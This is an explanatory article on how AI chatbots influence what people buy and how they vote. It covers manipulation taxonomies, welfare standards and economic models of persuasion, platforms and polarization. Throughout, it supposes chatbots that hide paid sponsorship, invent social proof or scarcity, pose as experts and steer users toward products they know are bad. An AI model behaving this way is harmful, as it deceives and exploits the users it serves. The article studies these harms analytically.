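# AI Influence on What People Buy and How They Vote: Manipulation, Welfare and Beneficial Persuasion

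## What manipulation is, and how to tell whether a person is better off

An AI chatbot can influence people's choices by recommending a product, arguing for a candidate, or answering a question in a way that favors one option. It may do this for a seller, a political campaign, the company that runs it, or the person who is asking. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study how strong this influence is and whom it serves. They take most of their terms, and many of their unsettled arguments, from a much older literature on advertising and political persuasion.

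A woman planning to buy a plain water bottle for $5 asks a shopping chatbot for one and, after a short conversation, buys a premium one for $9. A man asks another chatbot about two candidates for mayor and ends up voting for the one he had been leaning against. Neither change is wrong in itself. People often change their minds in conversation, and sometimes they should. The plain bottle might leak, or the candidate the man first favoured might plan to close the library he uses.

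But suppose the bottle maker had paid for the recommendation and the chatbot didn't disclose it, or the other chatbot invented a crowd of neighbours who had already switched candidates. These are faults in how the chatbots changed someone's mind. The shopper might also regret buying the bottle even if everything the chatbot told her was true. Her regret is about what happened to her afterwards, and it can occur without any fault in the conversation.

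### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Much AI research has adopted the taxonomy in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Its broadest category is influence, which includes coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses an incentive that a person cannot reasonably refuse, such as a threat of violence, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief, preference or action through communication that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. Playing on someone's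 guilt can be manipulative even if it creates no false belief.

These definitions depend on what a text is likely to do to its reader, so they apply whether or not a language model can intend anything. This is useful because researchers disagree about whether it can. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish random error from "strategic deception", a term they reserve for systems whose misleading output depends on rewards or instructions. A chatbot that occasionally gets facts about bottles wrong is unreliable, but one that gets them wrong only when a sponsor's bottle is involved is strategically deceptive, whatever is happening inside it.

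Rational persuasion and manipulation are easier to distinguish in theory than in a transcript. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a sharp line between them, and give the selective use of facts as an example. The shopping chatbot might list three real merits of the premium bottle without mentioning that the plain one shares two of them. Every sentence would be true, but the shopper would be misled about how much the bottles differ.

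Philosophers have not settled what makes influence manipulative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) equates manipulation with hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. That definition fits undisclosed sponsorship well. The philosopher Robert Noggle points out in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) that it fits nagging and guilt trips badly, since the target usually knows exactly what the other person wants.

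Noggle (1996) proposed in *Manipulative Actions* that manipulation is a kind of trickery. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard to meet (a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation), and the manipulator tries to make them fall short of it. This account covers lies and misplaced guilt, but a person can nag without tricking anyone. Other philosophers therefore treat some manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, as when a doctor makes plain how upset he will be if the patient refuses a drug. Noggle has recently tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both work by inducing a mistake, which can be either a faulty belief or feeling, or giving in against one's own better judgement. He concedes that the part about giving in has yet to convince people.

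The dispute matters mostly in borderline cases. A chatbot that openly pleads with a user to stay is manipulative if pressure is enough, but not if manipulation has to be hidden. A broad definition includes both open pressure and hidden influence. It treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, whether by concealing an aim, misleading them, exploiting a bias or wearing them down.

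The words "steering" and "nudge" cover milder or more neutral cases. Steering means moving a person toward an option someone has already picked, whether or not it is good for that person. A nudge, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is a change in how options are presented that predictably changes what people choose, without removing any option or changing its cost much. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. A surgeon may also be nudging if she quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate, knowing that patients agree more readily when they hear the survival rate.

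Some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, but that does not justify deliberate influence of the same kind. Defenders of nudges say that choosing what sits at eye level on a shelf cannot be manipulation, because something has to sit there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the counterexample of a passenger on a packed subway car, who will inevitably bump into people but is not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. This example does not show that all nudges are manipulative, and philosophers have not agreed on which ones are.

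### The biases that persuaders use

Many manipulative techniques rely on mental shortcuts that serve people well most of the time. El-Sayed and colleagues list anchoring, pressure to conform and false authority among the ways AI can persuade. The others below come from general behavioural research. False scarcity is strictly a tactic rather than a shortcut, and it relies on people's habit of wanting what seems about to run out.

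| Bias or tactic | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The first figure or option pulls later judgements toward it | The chatbot mentions a $30 bottle first, and $9 then looks cheap |
| Social proof | People take what others do as a guide to what they should do | The voter hears that most of his street has switched sides |
| False scarcity | A thing seems more valuable because the seller has invented a shortage | The chatbot reports two bottles left while the warehouse is full |
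| Present bias | Costs and rewards today outweigh larger ones later | A free first month draws the shopper into a subscription that costs her $100 a year |
| Limited attention | People take in only part of what is in front of them | The delivery fee sits in the last line of a long answer |
| Deference to apparent authority | People trust what sounds expert | The chatbot poses as a constitutional lawyer |

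Most of these have an honest counterpart. If only two bottles really are left, telling the shopper so is information.

Tailoring a message to its recipient differs from exploiting a bias, and El-Sayed and colleagues put it at the low end of their ranking of risks. It is reasonable to tell someone in a hurry that the train is fast and someone worried about the climate that it is clean, because each fact is relevant to that person's concerns. But the same knowledge of a person makes other techniques work better. Fearmongering, for example, is more effective on a reader the system has already identified as anxious.

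### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong of undermining someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, the loss that follows from the resulting choice. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. For example, someone might use good arguments to persuade a babysitter to serve a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation always involves process harm, but it may or may not leave the person worse off.

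Noggle's Stanford entry offers a reason to count process harm even when the person benefits. He imagines a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A man named Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would excuse him, yet it would have been better if he had found an honest way to the same end. This is what philosophers mean when they call manipulation *pro tanto* wrong: there is always a reason against it, though stronger reasons can outweigh it. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen disagrees. He argues that small manipulations, such as quietly calming someone's insecurities at a party, help social life go smoothly, and he thinks it implausible that manipulation is inherently bad. His position depends on defining manipulation very broadly, and anyone who accepts it still has to explain why the bad cases are bad.

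A manipulated shopper can be harmed by losing a few dollars and by being tricked. Susser and colleagues regard the challenge to her autonomy as the deeper harm. A single vote rarely decides an election, so a manipulated voter may suffer almost nothing from voting the wrong way, and any damage that does follow falls on everyone in the city. How a person is persuaded therefore matters more in politics than in shopping. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of deliberation, in which "no force except that of the better argument" should count.

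Watching the process also has a practical advantage, because outcomes depend heavily on circumstances. Advice to count calories helps one person and endangers another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues also expected that process harm would tend to lead to bad outcomes, since a person whose reasoning is impaired chooses less well. But a later Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs and behaviour moved. Such movement is only a stand-in for harm, because a person can change her mind and be better off for it, but the finding is enough to show that one kind of harm can't simply be inferred from the other. Legal standards can differ too. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they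 cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

### Beliefs, wants and prices

*The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003), a survey of a century of research, sorts economists' explanations of why people respond to advertising into three views. Advertising may inform buyers, change their tastes, or be something they enjoy along with the product. Bagwell concludes that no single view holds in every setting, and there is little reason to expect chatbots' influence to be simpler to explain.

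If the chatbot convinces the shopper that the premium bottle keeps water cold for a day, it has changed a belief. She still wants cold water but has a new view of how to get it. If it leaves her caring about being seen with the right bottle, it has changed a preference. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a correction would undo the change. A test showing that the water warms up in an hour would undo the new belief but not the new preference. Real conversations mix the two, because a belief about what stylish people carry can become a wish to carry it.

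Charging different people different prices is neither of these. Suppose the chatbot infers that the shopper would pay up to $10 for the plain bottle and quotes her $9.50 instead of $5. Her wants and her beliefs about the bottle stay the same, but she keeps only 50 cents of the benefit instead of $5. She has a complaint about fairness, and perhaps about privacy, but nobody has persuaded her of anything. The practices do interact. Bagwell notes that a firm that can target adverts at particular groups and charge each group a different price may capture the value its adverts create. Such a firm is more likely to advertise at the level that is best for society, even if its customers see little of the gain.

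### Better off by which standard?

When persuasion changes only beliefs, a natural test of whether it helped is to check those beliefs against the facts. Changes in preference are harder to judge. In the earlier example of the two bottles, we can measure the value of each by the most the shopper would pay for it. We assume that the advert tells her nothing new about either bottle and changes only what she wants.

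| | Price | Value before the advert | Net gain before | Value after the advert | Net gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottle | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Premium bottle | 9 | 8 | −1 | 16 | 7 |

Before seeing the advert, a shopper buys the plain bottle, and afterwards she buys the premium one. The switch lowers her welfare from 5 to −1, a loss of 6, if it is judged by her old tastes, but raises it from 5 to 7, a gain of 2, if it is judged by her new ones. The two calculations differ only in which tastes are used to value the bottles. A rule for choosing which calculation to use is called a welfare standard, and economists have proposed several.

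Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, looked for a conclusion that would hold by earlier tastes and later tastes alike. Imagine a monopolist that advertises slightly more and can charge a slightly higher price as a result. Write ΔΠ for the change in its profit, D for the number of units people were already buying, and ΔP for the rise in price. In Bagwell's presentation, the change in total welfare, adding buyers and firm together, is roughly

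ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − D × ΔP

Part of the firm's extra profit comes from charging a higher price on units that people would have bought anyway. The second term subtracts this money because it only moves from buyers to the firm, with no gain to society. A firm that maximises profit advertises until a little more would add nothing to its profit. At that point ΔΠ is zero, so a little more advertising would lower welfare. The last bit it bought also lowered welfare, so the firm has advertised too much. The formula is the same for old and new tastes because the gap between them is too small to matter when the change in advertising is small.

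This result is impressive, but *Advertising and Welfare* (Shapiro, 1980), a comment on the original paper, showed that it can fail when there is more than one consumer. Dixit and Norman assume that before the advert, the product was already going to the people who value it most, judged by tastes after the advert. If it wasn't, advertising can bring gains that their calculation leaves out. Bagwell adds that the evidence that advertising raises prices is mixed. The agreement between old and new tastes also holds only for small changes, and the shopper's valuation of the premium bottle doubled.

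We therefore still have to choose between judging by a person's earlier tastes and judging by their later ones, and both standards have problems. If we judge by earlier tastes, nobody ever gains from acquiring a taste, which is hard to believe of someone who came to love opera after a friend dragged them to one. Judging by later tastes favors the persuader, because a system that could make people want anything would always appear to have done them good.

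Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoid the problem by denying that tastes change. They argue that the advert is a complement to the product and makes it more enjoyable to own, as fame adds to the pleasure of owning a famous brand. On this view the extra $8 of value is a real benefit, and the right comparison is between her whole situation before and after, which improves from 5 to 7.

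Here that gives the same answer as judging by her later tastes, but it need not. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, observes that an advert works just as well by making people discontented with what they already have. Suppose the advert makes the plain bottle embarrassing, so that its value to her falls to 5, while the value of the premium one rises only to 10. She still switches. By her new tastes she gains 1 from switching (from 0 to 1), yet she is 4 worse off than before she saw the advert (from 5 to 1). Becker and Murphy's theory allows for an advert that lowers welfare while raising demand, which they call a "bad". The test is whether people will pay to receive the advert or have to be paid to accept it. Quiggin concludes that most of what people think of as advertising is a bad.

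The test only works if viewers can refuse the advert, and Bagwell points out that they cannot refuse pop-ups or posters on buses. A sales pitch inside a chatbot's advice is worse in this respect, because the user cannot refuse the pitch without also losing the advice, and may not know that the pitch is there. A deeper problem is that the test gives no grounds for objecting to a lie that people believe, because it counts satisfaction based on a mistake as equal to any other. In an earlier version of the theory, George Stigler and Gary Becker wrote that advertising leads a household to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product.

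Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge welfare from choices alone. They count one option as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. This standard never overrules what people choose, and it avoids measuring happiness, which Bernheim argues elsewhere runs into serious conceptual difficulties. But it often can't rank two options. The shopper chose plain before the advert and premium after it, so neither is unambiguously better.

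Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements to their method, such as setting aside choices that rest on an identifiable error. If the chatbot lied about the premium bottle, we can set aside the second choice and rank the plain bottle higher. If it only made the premium bottle seem glamorous, there is no error to identify, and the method again can't rank the two. The method therefore works best for deception and the cruder biases, and worst for pure preference change. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides what counts as an error.

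The remaining standard is the person's own informed judgement, meaning what she would choose if she knew the relevant facts, including who was trying to influence her and how, and had time to think it over. It is the easiest standard to apply to voters, who have no prices to compare. The test is whether a voter would stand by his vote after learning who paid for the chatbot and what it had left out. Its weakness is that the fully informed person is usually hypothetical, so a confident adviser can claim to know what she would choose. Even when researchers go back and ask the real person, the persuasion has already changed her, and the wording of their questions may influence her answer.

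None of these standards works in every case, but they sometimes agree. If a chatbot lies to talk someone into buying a worse product, that person is worse off whether we judge by their earlier tastes, their choices corrected for mistakes, or their informed judgement. The cases are harder when the person knows the facts, has come to want something new, and is glad of the change.

### Reading the size of an effect

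Researchers report the results of persuasion experiments in a few standard units. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If 20% of shoppers choose the premium bottle without a chatbot and 30% choose it with one, the effect is 10 percentage points, which is also a 50% relative increase. For attitudes, researchers often use the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations.

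Neither figure means much unless the chatbot caused the difference. People who choose to talk to a shopping assistant may already have been readier to spend. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who talks to the chatbot and who goes into a control group. With enough people, the groups then differ, on average, only in that respect. The result also depends on what the control group does instead. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the reported effects show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. This is a stricter comparison than one with no information.

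## Economic models: when cheap, well-informed persuasion harms buyers and voters

An experiment can measure how much a chatbot sways people, but only in the setting the researchers chose. Economists use models to ask more generally when we should expect an audience to lose by listening to a well-informed persuader whose messages cost almost nothing. A model can't show how common such losses are, but it can show which assumptions they depend on, and we can then check whether those assumptions hold for real buyers and voters.

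### A persuader whose aim everyone knows

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the usual benchmark. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

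If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He can get more convictions with an imperfect one. Suppose that out of 100 defendants, his test comes back "guilty" for all 30 guilty people and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge sees 60 "guilty" results and knows that half of them are wrong, so she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when indifferent, so she convicts all 60.

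The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would have given him, even though the judge knew what he was doing all along. Yet she is no worse off than if she had acquitted everybody, which would have made her right about 70 defendants in 100. She now correctly convicts 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right about 70. She has only missed out on the benefit of a perfect investigation, which would have made her right every time.

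The only mathematical limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs after the evidence must average out to her belief before it. Here she thinks guilt 50% likely in 60% of cases and impossible in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, her initial belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some honest investigation can produce any spread of beliefs that meets this condition, so the prosecutor picks the spread that gives him the best chance of a conviction. That spread leaves the judge certain of innocence when she acquits and with only just enough reason to convict when she convicts.

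A rational listener can't lose on average from this kind of persuasion, because she could always ignore the evidence and do what she would have done anyway. She can still lose in a particular case, and other people can be worse off even on average. For every 100 defendants, the judge now convicts 30 innocent people, when she would have convicted none without the investigation.

A shopping chatbot fits this model if it reports its comparisons truthfully, its designers choose which comparisons it makes, and the shopper knows all this. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the theory to test how persuasive language models are. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum post prompted by worries about persuasive AI, the economist Karthik Tadepalli doubts that the theory carries over easily, because it requires a list of all possible states of the world. The courtroom example has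 only two states, but a question about Apple would need one for every combination of iPhone sales, time spent on Macs and any other relevant factor.

The listener also loses her protection if she misunderstands the messages. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a listener who doesn't realise that separate messages may share a source. Suppose several witnesses read the same lab report and each tells the judge that the result was "guilty". The first raises her belief in guilt from 30% to 50%. If she treats the others as new evidence, the second raises it to 70% and the third to about 84%. Levy and colleagues prove that a sender with unlimited messages can lead such a listener to any belief, whatever the truth is. The prosecutor could then get all 100 defendants convicted, though only 30 are guilty.

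Because of this result, the cost of messages matters. A seller who has to pay a writer for each fake review will run out of money while readers still trust the reviews. With a language model, the same seller can produce a thousand reviews that look independent for very little money.

### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which big data can either match people with better products, as optimists expect, or help companies change people's behaviour for profit, as the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff expects. The outcome depends mainly on how long a bad product can keep looking good.

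In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. Each product is either good, worth 1 to her for as long as she uses it, or bad, worth 0. She can't tell which at the start and learns only from bad news, which a good product never produces. An ordinary bad product produces it at a rate γ (gamma), so on average she finds out after a time of 1/γ.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, some bad products are also "glossy", meaning that something makes them look good at first, such as an attractive appearance or delayed costs. A glossy product produces no bad news until the gloss wears off, which happens at a rate ρ (rho), or after 1/ρ on average. It then produces bad news like any other bad product. Their main example is mobile games such as Candy Crush and FarmVille, which attract people with polished graphics and easy early wins before the in-game purchases begin.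 An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), also discusses credit cards and subscriptions with delayed costs, and beauty adverts timed for moments when people feel vulnerable.

The user knows roughly how many products are glossy and allows for it. The platform always charges exactly what she believes a product is worth. As time passes without bad news, she grows more confident in the product and the platform raises the price to match. Before AI, the platform knows no more than she does. It offers the product she rates highest and moves on to the next when bad news arrives. In this case her beliefs are right on average, so the prices she pays are too, and she breaks even.

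Once the platform has AI, it can use data about similar people to work out which products will be glossy for a user. The data don't directly reveal quality, but the platform can infer that these products are bad because every glossy product in the model is bad. The user's only mistake is not realising that the platform knows which products will be glossy for her, so she infers nothing from what it chooses to offer.

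This knowledge gives the platform a reason to avoid glossy products and a reason to push them. A glossy product will eventually disappoint the user, which will end its sales. But it can't disappoint her until the gloss wears off, and meanwhile her growing confidence lets the platform keep raising the price. Acemoglu and colleagues call these the helpfulness effect and the manipulation effect. If the gloss is short-lived, the helpfulness effect is stronger, so the platform guides the user away from glossy products and both of them gain. If the gloss is long-lived, the platform steers her toward products it knows to be bad, and its profit rises while her welfare and their combined welfare fall. In that case, adding more products makes her even worse off.

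### A worked example of the switch

A simplified example shows more easily why the platform changes sides. Its numbers are invented, and it has a fixed price, which the original model does not. Every product costs 0.5 a month. Half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. Bad news arrives at a rate of γ = 1 a month once no gloss is hiding it, and platform and user both discount the future at r = 0.05 a month. The platform offers one product until bad news arrives, and then the user leaves for good. The example depends on her leaving, because if she stayed, the platform would collect 0.5 every month whatever it sold and would have no reason to care what she thought.

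We can measure the platform's earnings as a share of what it would get from a user who never left. With a glossy product, the gloss has to wear off and then the bad news has to arrive. Per unit of price, the platform earns

1 − [ρ/(ρ + r)] × [γ/(γ + r)]

A product without gloss has a two-thirds chance of being good, in which case the user never leaves and the platform earns about 1. If the product is bad, the platform earns only about 0.05 before the user finds out. The platform therefore earns about 0.68 on average.

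A glossy product earns more than that whenever ρ is below 0.025, meaning the gloss lasts more than 40 months on average. The speed of bad news doesn't affect the comparison, and with these proportions of products the switch always comes where ρ is half the discount rate, r. A platform that cares more about the future will therefore turn to manipulation only if the gloss lasts longer. If r were 0.025, the gloss would have to last more than 80 months on average.

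The table gives results for gloss that lasts 10 months and gloss that lasts 100. The user's welfare would be 0.5 if she always had a good product and −0.5 if she always had a bad one.

| | Gloss lasts 10 months (ρ = 0.1) | Gloss lasts 100 months (ρ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| What an informed platform offers | A product without gloss | A glossy product |
| User's welfare, uninformed platform | 0.20 | 0.14 |
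| User's welfare, informed platform | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Platform's earnings, uninformed | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Platform's earnings, informed | 0.34 | 0.42 |

With long-lasting gloss, the platform gains 0.06 from its knowledge and the user loses 0.56. Most of her loss is the value of the good product she would otherwise have had some chance of getting, and nobody else receives that value.

The table assumes that the platform stocks both kinds of product. With only one product, the platform can't use its knowledge, and with long-lasting gloss the user gets the same 0.14 as before. If we draw more products at random, her welfare falls to about 0 with two, −0.24 with five and −0.38 with ten, because a longer catalogue is more likely to contain a glossy product. With short-lived gloss, a second product raises her welfare from 0.20 to 0.29. Acemoglu and colleagues prove their own version of the harmful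 case only for a catalogue that is already fairly long and for users who start with similar opinions of everything in it.

This result depends mostly on the user's one mistake. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if she knew what the platform knew, she could treat any offer other than her own favourite as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could then no longer use its knowledge to manipulate her or to help her. The assumption that people don't notice the manipulation is at least plausible for chatbots, since shoppers in the experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) were largely unaware that the AI was persuading them. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether people would stay unaware after years of experience.

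The model also gives gloss no value of its own. Becker and Murphy, who counted an advert as part of what the buyer enjoys, would object that someone who buys a handsome kettle may like looking at it. That objection is fair for kettles but much weaker for hidden fees. The model also includes no estimate of ρ for any real product. We can guess that people get bored with a dull game within weeks, while someone with an overpriced pension fund may not notice for decades. If so, the products to worry about are those whose quality takes a long time to become clear, and a high return rate in the first month would be a poor way to identify them.

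### Why an honest rival may not come to the rescue

The platform in this model has no competitors, but even an honest competitor might not want to expose it and take its customers. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, use an example about hotels to explain why.

Suppose a Hilton room costs $100 to supply, and guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost Hilton nothing. Competition then pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival called Transparent offers rooms at $100 with free extras and warns everyone about Hilton's charges. A guest who hears the warning learns that she can take the $80 room and avoid the extras by using her own phone and coming by taxi. If avoiding them is $10 worth of trouble, her stay costs her $90,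 which is still less than Transparent's $100, so Transparent wins none of Hilton's guests by warning them.

Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Educating a customer helps her but hurts both firms, so neither does it. This holds even when advertising is free and the market has many firms. Naive guests therefore keep subsidizing the rooms of savvy guests.

That subsidy shrinks as the share of naive guests falls, so Transparent can begin to compete for savvy guests. If 60% of guests are naive, Hilton collects an average of $12 per guest in extras and charges $88 for the room. A savvy guest stays with Hilton because her total, including $10 for the trouble of avoiding the extras, is $98, less than Transparent's $100. If 40% are naive, the room is $92 and her total is $102, so she chooses Transparent. The threshold is the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge, here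 10/20, or half. When the naive share is below this, there is an equilibrium in which firms disclose their prices.

The same ratio implies that an AI assistant can help its users without making sellers more honest. Suppose an assistant cuts the trouble of avoiding Hilton's extras from $10 to $2. Hidden charges can then survive even if only a little over 10% of guests are naive, because savvy guests have even less reason to leave. However, the assistant might also turn many naive guests into savvy ones. Researchers have begun to simulate markets in which AI agents do the buying.

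The evidence that Gabaix and Laibson cite fits their account without proving it. In one survey, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer, although ink could cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. But buyers might be just as ignorant if the information were simply hard to find. Stronger evidence is that bank customers pay fewer hidden fees the longer they have been with the bank, as one would expect if they had not expected the fees at first. Such learning should gradually reduce hidden charges, but new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new charges.

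George Akerlof and Robert Shiller make a broader argument in their book *Phishing for Phools* (2015). Just as supermarket shoppers quickly fill any checkout line that is shorter than the rest, some seller will exploit any weakness that can be turned to profit, and a firm that holds back on principle will lose business to one that doesn't. This explains why we should expect attempts at exploitation in competitive markets. It is less helpful for predicting how many buyers will see through them, which decided the outcome in the hotel example.

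People who earn a living by informing buyers, such as publishers of consumer magazines, don't have the hotels' problem, but Gabaix and Laibson note that they can have interests of their own. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend active investing, which gives readers a reason to buy the next issue. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest supporting new platforms that can credibly commit to different policies on data and pricing. Such a commitment is hard to make credible, because users who can't recognise gloss can't easily check whether a platform has stopped exploiting it.

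### When explaining the algorithm backfires

Transparency, another remedy on Acemoglu and colleagues' list, can hurt even fully rational buyers, as Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026) find in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*. It seems to suit Acemoglu and colleagues' model because the user's only mistake there is not knowing what the platform knows. In Boleslavsky and colleagues' model, a platform sells two products, makes more money on one, and decides which to show first. It knows which product suits the buyer better. Some buyers are too busy to look past the first product, while others keep looking if they think it worth the effort.

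If the algorithm is secret, the platform does best by always showing the profitable product first, and buyers learn nothing from the order. If buyers understand the algorithm, they can learn from the order. When a buyer thinks there is a fair chance that the profitable product will suit her, the platform shows it first more often when it does suit her than when it doesn't. She can then buy it with more confidence, and she is better off.

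If the buyer instead starts out doubtful about the profitable product, the platform sometimes puts the other product first even when the profitable one would suit her better. A buyer who understands the algorithm takes this as a hint to keep looking and searches until she finds the product the platform wanted to sell her. She may end up better or worse off. A busy buyer takes the first product, which is the wrong one for her, and is worse off than under secrecy.

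The judge was safe because she could ignore the prosecutor's evidence, but a busy buyer can't ignore the order of the products, since it determines what she buys. Boleslavsky and colleagues also consider a transparent recommendation separate from the ranking. The platform then uses the recommendation to inform buyers and returns to putting the profitable product first, which leaves buyers no better off than under secrecy. These results assume that people understand a published algorithm perfectly. People won't understand real disclosures that well, so disclosure may do less good than the theory allows, and also less of this particular harm.

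### Voters who lose without being fooled

In an election, a voter has to live with other people's choices as well as her own, and this is enough to remove the protection that the judge had. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters, whom we can call Ann, Ben and Carol, who decide by majority whether to adopt a proposal. If it passes, one of them will gain 1.1 and the other two will lose 1 each, but nobody knows who will gain, and each is equally likely to. Every voter therefore expects to lose 0.3, so all three would vote no. If they knew who would gain, they would still reject the proposal, by two votes to one.

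A politician who wants the proposal to pass commissions a study that will truthfully identify one loser and reveal nothing else. All three voters know why the politician ordered it. Suppose it identifies Carol. Ann and Ben now each have an even chance of being the winner, which gives them an expected gain of 0.05, so they vote yes. The same thing happens whichever loser the study identifies, so the proposal always passes, and each voter is 0.3 worse off on average than if there had been no study.

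Ann could ignore the study, but she can't make Ben and Carol ignore it. If the decision had to be unanimous, each voter would have a veto and none could lose on average. Alonso and Câmara show more generally that under simple majority rule the politician's influence never leaves a majority better off, and can leave a majority worse off even when all the voters would agree on the right decision if they knew the facts. They suggest supermajority rules as a partial defence, since the politician then has to provide better information to win. Legislatures and juries could use such rules, but requiring unanimity to elect a mayor would be impractical.

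Everyone in this example reads the same study. A campaign that can talk to each voter separately through a chatbot has at least as much power, since it could still tell everyone the same thing.

### Why a ruler might prefer a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) treats public opinion as something a ruling elite can pay to change, without modeling information. In each period the elite wants one of two policies, and events can change its preference. It can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. Small shifts in opinion are cheap, and larger ones cost disproportionately more.

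Suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to the elite, and that moving a share x of the public costs k × x². The elite will pay for a shift only if it costs no more than 1. At k = 25 the limit is 20 percentage points, because 25 × 0.2² = 1. At k = 4 it is 50 points, which is enough to split even a unanimous public in half. Kunievsky studies what happens as AI lowers k.

An elite that considers only the current period would leave opinion alone if a majority already agreed with it. Otherwise, it would raise support to exactly 50%, or do nothing if that cost too much. An elite that expects to stay in power can gain by weakening support for its own policy, because it may later want the opposite one. Suppose k = 25, 65% of the public support the policy it wants today, and there is an even chance that it will want the opposite policy next period. Lowering support from 65% to 50% at that point would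 cost 0.56. If the elite spends 0.06 now to lower support to 60%, the later move will cost only 0.25, and its expected total cost falls from 0.28 to 0.19.

Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". He proves that a single elite in this position never moves opinion away from an even split, however long it expects to rule. A divided public is insurance for such an elite, because tipping opinion either way costs little.

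Cheaper persuasion extends this pull to societies where changing opinion used to be too expensive. If 90% of the public agree, the elite in our two-period example does nothing at k = 25, but at k = 4 it lowers support to about 77%. Starting from 65%, however, it moves opinion by the same 5 points at either cost, because cheaper persuasion makes the insurance less expensive but also less necessary. Kunievsky's proof that lower costs speed up polarization holds the value of the future fixed, so it omits the reduced need for insurance. His numerical solutions include both effects, and in them lower costs still bring faster movement from a wider range of starting points.

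Adding a second elite can make persuasion unite the public instead of dividing it. Suppose that two elites take turns in power and always want opposite things. Support is again 65%, k is 25, and today's elite is content with the majority view. If it leaves opinion where it is, its rival will find it worthwhile to tip the majority next period if the majority is against it. But if today's elite raises support to 70%, the rival would have to move opinion by 20 points, which costs as much as winning is worth, so it leaves opinion alone. The policy stays in place, with an even chance that today's elite will still want it. Raising support costs today's elite 0.06, the same amount the lone elite spent on dividing the public. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions.

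Rivalry between elites works against division only while persuasion remains fairly expensive. At k = 4, today's elite would need to win over the entire public to deter its rival, and at lower values nothing would deter the rival. In Kunievsky's numerical solutions, two elites with low enough costs both return to the even split. Field experiments can estimate the cost of persuading one voter, but k covers a whole country, and nobody knows its value or how fast it is falling.

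Several of the model's assumptions are questionable. Kunievsky assumes that the cost of moving opinion depends only on how far it moves, which makes a bitterly divided country the easiest to tip. But people who dislike the other side may be the hardest to persuade, which would make an even split poor insurance. He acknowledges that his measure leaves out this hostility. He also assumes that opinion stays where the elite puts it. If it drifted back between elections, both the insurance and the lock would be worth less. Insurance is also less useful to an elite whose aims seldom change.

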